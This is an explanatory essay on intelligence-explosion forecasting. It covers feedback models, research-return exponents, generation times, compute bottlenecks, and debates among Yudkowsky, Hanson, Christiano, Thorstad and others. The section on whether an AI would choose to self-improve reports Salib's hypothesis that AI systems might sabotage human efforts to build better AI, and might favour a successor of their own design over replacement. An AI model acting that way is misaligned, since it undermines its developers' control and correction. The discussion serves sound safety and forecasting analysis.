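AI research since then has mostly supported Hanson's view that progress comes in small steps. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three every year for a decade. Most of this came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind most language models. But small steps can still add up to fast progress, as a threefold gain every year shows. Hanson's point about social growth is also somewhat weaker when a single company can run a very large population of AI researchers in its data centres.

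The two men argued about this again at length in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in brain design had made an enormous difference between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture, and that a new AI would have no such advantage over a civilisation that already had culture.

Hanson also expected fast growth. He thought that computer emulations of human brains might arrive before any AI designed from scratch, and that the world economy would then double somewhere between once a month and once a year. His dispute with Yudkowsky was over whether the acceleration would happen across the whole economy, as Hanson expected, or inside one system that could leave everyone else behind, as Yudkowsky expected.

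### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to turn the debate into a question that evidence could answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked what return an AI gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it means the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and described three possible futures.

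If *k* is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computation. Suppose an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself and gets back the logarithm of that number, which is 6. It now has 1,000,006 units to invest, and the logarithm of that is about 6.000003, so reinvestment adds practically nothing. In this scenario, engineers might build an AI as clever as John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the cost, because the real von Neumann had already made the easy discoveries.

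Yudkowsky used "combustion" for the case where *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they learn, yet for decades it has grown only roughly exponentially. On this view, AI researchers would join that process and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributed the position to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

An intelligence explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and a short wait between rounds. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence apparently didn't get exponentially harder to improve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains bigger or faster. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers.

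The evidence from evolution is thin because it covers only one lineage and a few intervals, and Yudkowsky himself called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He didn't expect anyone to calculate *k* for an AI, because nobody understood intelligence as well as physicists understood uranium. He hoped only that people on each side would state their assumptions precisely enough for some of those assumptions to be proved wrong later.

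### Christiano's smoother path

Paul Christiano thinks *k* passed 1 long ago, and he rejects the idea that something dramatic happens when it does. People and their tools already form a system that improves itself, since better computers and software help researchers make still better ones. If this feedback weren't self-sustaining, technology wouldn't keep advancing. The process is slow by human standards because each round of improvement takes years.

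Christiano expects AI to make research slightly faster before it makes it radically faster. An AI that writes mediocre code makes AI research slightly more productive, a better AI makes it more productive still, and so on until AI does most of the work. No early AI has to start a chain reaction of self-improvement by itself, and by the time one could, research would already have been speeding up for some time. Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal about how fast later progress will be from how fast human researchers are improving AI now.

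This fits the toy model of feedback if the model covers researchers and AI together. An AI's own *k* might rise from 0.4 to 1.2 without a visible break in the trend, because people were already supplying the improvements that the AI couldn't make.

Nate Soares replied that the evidence still points to thresholds, because humans crossed one that chimpanzees didn't. A method that lets an AI do one science well would probably let it do the others too, so it could gain these abilities together. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky might earlier have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds of this kind.

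The record up to 2026 fits Christiano's view better. AI helped with research for years before anyone could plausibly say that it had doubled the pace, and the evidence for a doubling still comes from one company. But Christiano's argument requires the intermediate stages to last long enough to notice. Progress could be continuous and still feel like an explosion if AI goes from slightly useful to better than any researcher in six months.

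### Returns to research effort

Economists have a standard way to describe this kind of feedback. Let *A* be some measure of AI capability. The simplest model makes its rate of growth depend on a power of its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *c* is a constant and *p* measures the strength of the feedback. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *p* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that *A* would become infinite on a particular date. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year in each case:

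| *p* | Tenth doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | about 16 days | 3.3 years |

The last row reaches infinity after 3.4 years. The three cases start out identical, so someone who saw only the first doubling couldn't tell them apart.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, explains how a model of research can produce such values. In the economist Charles Jones's account of innovation, the growth of knowledge is

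d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0, because good ideas become harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3. With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so growth is slower than exponential.

Now suppose AI does the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of its software. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which in this example is 1.5. Ideas are still getting harder to find at the same rate, but the supply of researchers grows more than fast enough to make up for it. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

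In this model, the company gains more AI researchers but not cleverer ones, so it describes only an explosion in labour. Cleverer researchers could make growth even faster. The model also assumes that research needs only researchers.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified assumptions like these. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often ends early. For example, a famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around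 11 billion.

He gives several reasons to expect AI to level off too. One is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014 only by greatly increasing their spending, as the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18. Another reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Physical limits are also close in some areas. Transistors, for example, are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

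His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential growth in computation has brought only steady gains in performance.

Thorstad's criticism of earlier arguments is hard to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionally better machine, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad notes that one example from the first days of computing is little evidence that such returns last. Bostrom's 2014 book included a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model assumed that AI capability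 had been doubling every 18 months with constant effort, but effort had been rising steeply.

Thorstad's positive case is weaker. Jones's equation already includes the falling productivity of research, and growth can accelerate anyway, as the example with a β of 0.3 shows. The drug and chip industries had no way to turn each discovery into more researchers. Thorstad also suggests that algorithms may be close to the best achievable because people have worked on them for so long, but they have improved threefold a year for a decade, with no sign yet of a limit.

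The contrast between exponential inputs and steady outputs depends partly on the choice of units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving steadily in rating but exponentially in those odds, and neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially either.

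Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to critics like Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is far easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right, because society would have trouble coping with ten years of progress in one year, whether or not growth then continued for many orders of magnitude.

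They also defend the strong version with a model in which doubling effective computation doubles the number of AI researchers. One reader of a draft objected that identical copies bring no new training or ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that if a company copied Ava, a talented engineer, her copies could retrain and think of new things, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader granted that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory". If he is right, λ falls as the copies multiply, and growth may slow before it becomes dramatic.

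Nobody can yet settle by measurement how far and how fast an AI that can improve itself would go. Growth accelerates if returns to research are above 1. A study of linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, estimated these returns with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, which leaves open whether growth would accelerate.

### The time to go around the loop

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI development happens in rounds. A company designs, trains and tests a model before that model can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

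The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, shows how much the time per generation matters. Its feedback factor *k* was 1.0006, and Yudkowsky reports that its output doubled every two minutes. Uranium releases a small share of its neutrons after a delay, and the reactor needed these to keep *k* above 1. Had *k* been 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the reactor would have been lethal. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how long each generation takes.

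In an AI's case, let *A*<sub>*n*</sub> be its capability after *n* rounds and *T*<sub>*n*</sub> the length of the *n*th round. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, such as a week, there are only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however fast it grows. It can still grow faster than any exponential. Growth reaches infinity on a particular date only if both of these conditions hold:

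- the times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to an infinite one.

If the rounds shorten too slowly, no amount of improvement per round produces a singularity. For example, if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit. If they shorten just slightly faster, with *T*<sub>*n*</sub> equal to 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, their total length is finite, and even small and shrinking gains are enough to produce a singularity.

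Ray Solomonoff's model from 1985 meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. But if factories need three months to make new chips, no doubling can take less than that. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months. Every later one takes three months, so speed grows exponentially, 16-fold every year, instead of becoming infinite.

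According to the essay, a minimum of this kind is very likely. Rewriting a scaffold takes seconds, training a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quick loops probably run out of improvements soon unless the slow ones also advance. The essay therefore suggests that growth might start at the human pace, accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off.

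Under this result, the forecast no longer includes infinite growth, but most of the danger remains. A tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade's progress every year. The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Monthly growth that rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern would not lead to a singularity, though many people would conclude that one was coming. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle which kind of growth is under way. The essay suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

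### Is computation the bottleneck?

In the model with a *p* of 1.5, the number of computers stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew through better software. Real researchers also need computers for experiments, so a million AI researchers waiting for the same machines might achieve little more than a thousand would.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" has grown about tenfold a year. Each year, better hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become three times as efficient. The product of these is about 11, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, or about 58% using a more recent estimate of sixfold algorithmic gains.

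So roughly half of recent growth has come from algorithmic progress, which AI researchers could speed up without building anything. If they doubled its pace, the threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and effective compute would grow 34-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Hardware and spending would keep growing at their current pace, since AI can't quickly speed up building a power station.

It is less clear whether algorithms can improve quickly while hardware improves slowly. Suppose a company has a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more computers. If research output grows with the square root of each, it rises tenfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimenting and the computers are already fully used, output doesn't rise at all. With better algorithms, a given experiment needs less computation. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers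 have to test them at full size, and the amount of computation in the largest training runs has risen about fourfold a year.

Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computation and investment, not to AI researchers, which suggests that hardware still matters a great deal. Limited computation is therefore a good reason to expect a slower explosion than the one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where the AI makes most of its early gains in software or on borrowed machines, but it isn't a reason to expect a fizzle. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

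### How high is the ceiling?

Every real process of growth eventually stops. Self-improvement might continue up to the limit of intelligence itself, which exists because even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several lower limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An AI might also stall because of a flaw in its initial system. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a practically omniscient AI.

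Some measures can reach infinity without much changing. A machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly at any length, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which companies should go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members proposed conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI wouldn't fill the universe with space probes, he recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026). He concluded that they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured self-improvement fizzling out, or producing a stronger version of present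 AI that stays mostly inside computers. Others pictured an AI that runs factories and robots but still thinks in ways people can follow, or one whose ideas people could no more understand than a dog could understand a choice between moving to Japan or Turkey. He knew of no good argument for expecting one of these outcomes over another.

### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

All these forecasts assume that an AI able to improve itself will do so. The usual reason is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this reasoning overlooks a danger to the AI, because if people should fear a more capable AI with different goals, a less capable AI should fear it for the same reasons.

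An AI couldn't easily avoid the problem by passing on its goals. Salib imagines a system that engineers reward for making paper clips. It might come to value something that accompanied the reward in training, such as bending metal. If it trains a better successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting paper clips is quicker and come to value casting. The first system would then see the successor as a powerful rival that wastes metal. Rewriting its own code wouldn't help, since the rewritten system could also end up with different goals. To prevent this, the first system would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that its makers intend, and it would have no great advantage over people at that.

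The outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities. Salib thinks that recognising the danger of a more powerful AI is the easiest, improving itself is harder, and solving alignment is hardest. Nearly everyone can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, few people can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI develops in the same order, it will recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and will hold back until it has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". AI systems might also sabotage human attempts to build better AI.

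The argument works best against improvements that change a system's goals, but many improvements don't obviously do that. An AI could run on faster chips, write itself better tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes when they finish a job. Salib replies that copies might compete with the original and that a large increase in speed might change the AI's goals, but he accepts that better hardware carries less risk. A series of such improvements could take an AI well beyond the human level and also help it solve alignment.

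An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon may also prefer a risky successor of its own design to one that people design. The proposed order, in which an AI understands the risk before it can improve itself, is also uncertain. EURISKO rewrote its own rules without understanding the risk, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine presumably did. Salib counts only deliberate improvement beyond the state of the art, which makes the order more plausible but leaves out systems that make such improvements by accident.

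In practice, companies mostly decide whether an AI improves itself. Models do AI research in 2026 because people tell them to, and Salib says that his argument doesn't cover AI that people use as a tool. When Conitzer asked an ordinary commercial model to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it, it did both without objecting. This hardly tests Salib's prediction, because the small model was no threat to the one that built it. But a developer could train an AI to cooperate with research on its successor, and would have a strong commercial reason to do so. Salib's argument is a reason to think self-improvement might stall, but it isn't strong enough to support a forecast that it will.

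### How the order of events changes a forecast

A forecaster has to decide when the feedback begins. In one kind of model, AI makes little difference to research until it can do nearly all of the work, and then the pace jumps. In the other, AI speeds up research throughout, as Christiano expects. An invented example shows how much the forecast depends on this choice.

Suppose people working without AI would need another six years to automate AI research completely, and that research then goes ten times as fast.

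| Speed-up before full automation | Time until full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 6 years |
| Constant at 1.7 | 3.5 years |
| Rises evenly with progress, from 1.7 to 10 | 1.3 years |

The forecasts agree on how hard the remaining research is and what happens afterwards, but their dates differ by almost five years. The current speed-up matters less than whether it keeps rising. If the speed-up started at 1 instead of 1.7 and rose to 10 in the same way, full automation would still take only about a year and a half.

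The same evidence also has different implications under the two kinds of model. The first kind predicts no significant acceleration until full automation, so Google's finding of none provides little reassurance. Under the second kind, that finding is good evidence that the end is still some way off. The estimate by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 is hard to fit into the first kind of model, and under the second it suggests that the end is closer.

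Forecasters also risk counting AI's help twice. The trend of the past year already includes whatever help AI gave during that year, so extending the trend and then multiplying by 1.7 counts that help again. To avoid this, a forecaster has to estimate how fast people would have gone without AI, which gets harder every year as fewer researchers work without it.

If the speed-up comes only after full automation, people have longer to prepare but may see no warning in the pace of progress. A gradual speed-up gives them a warning but much less time to act on it.
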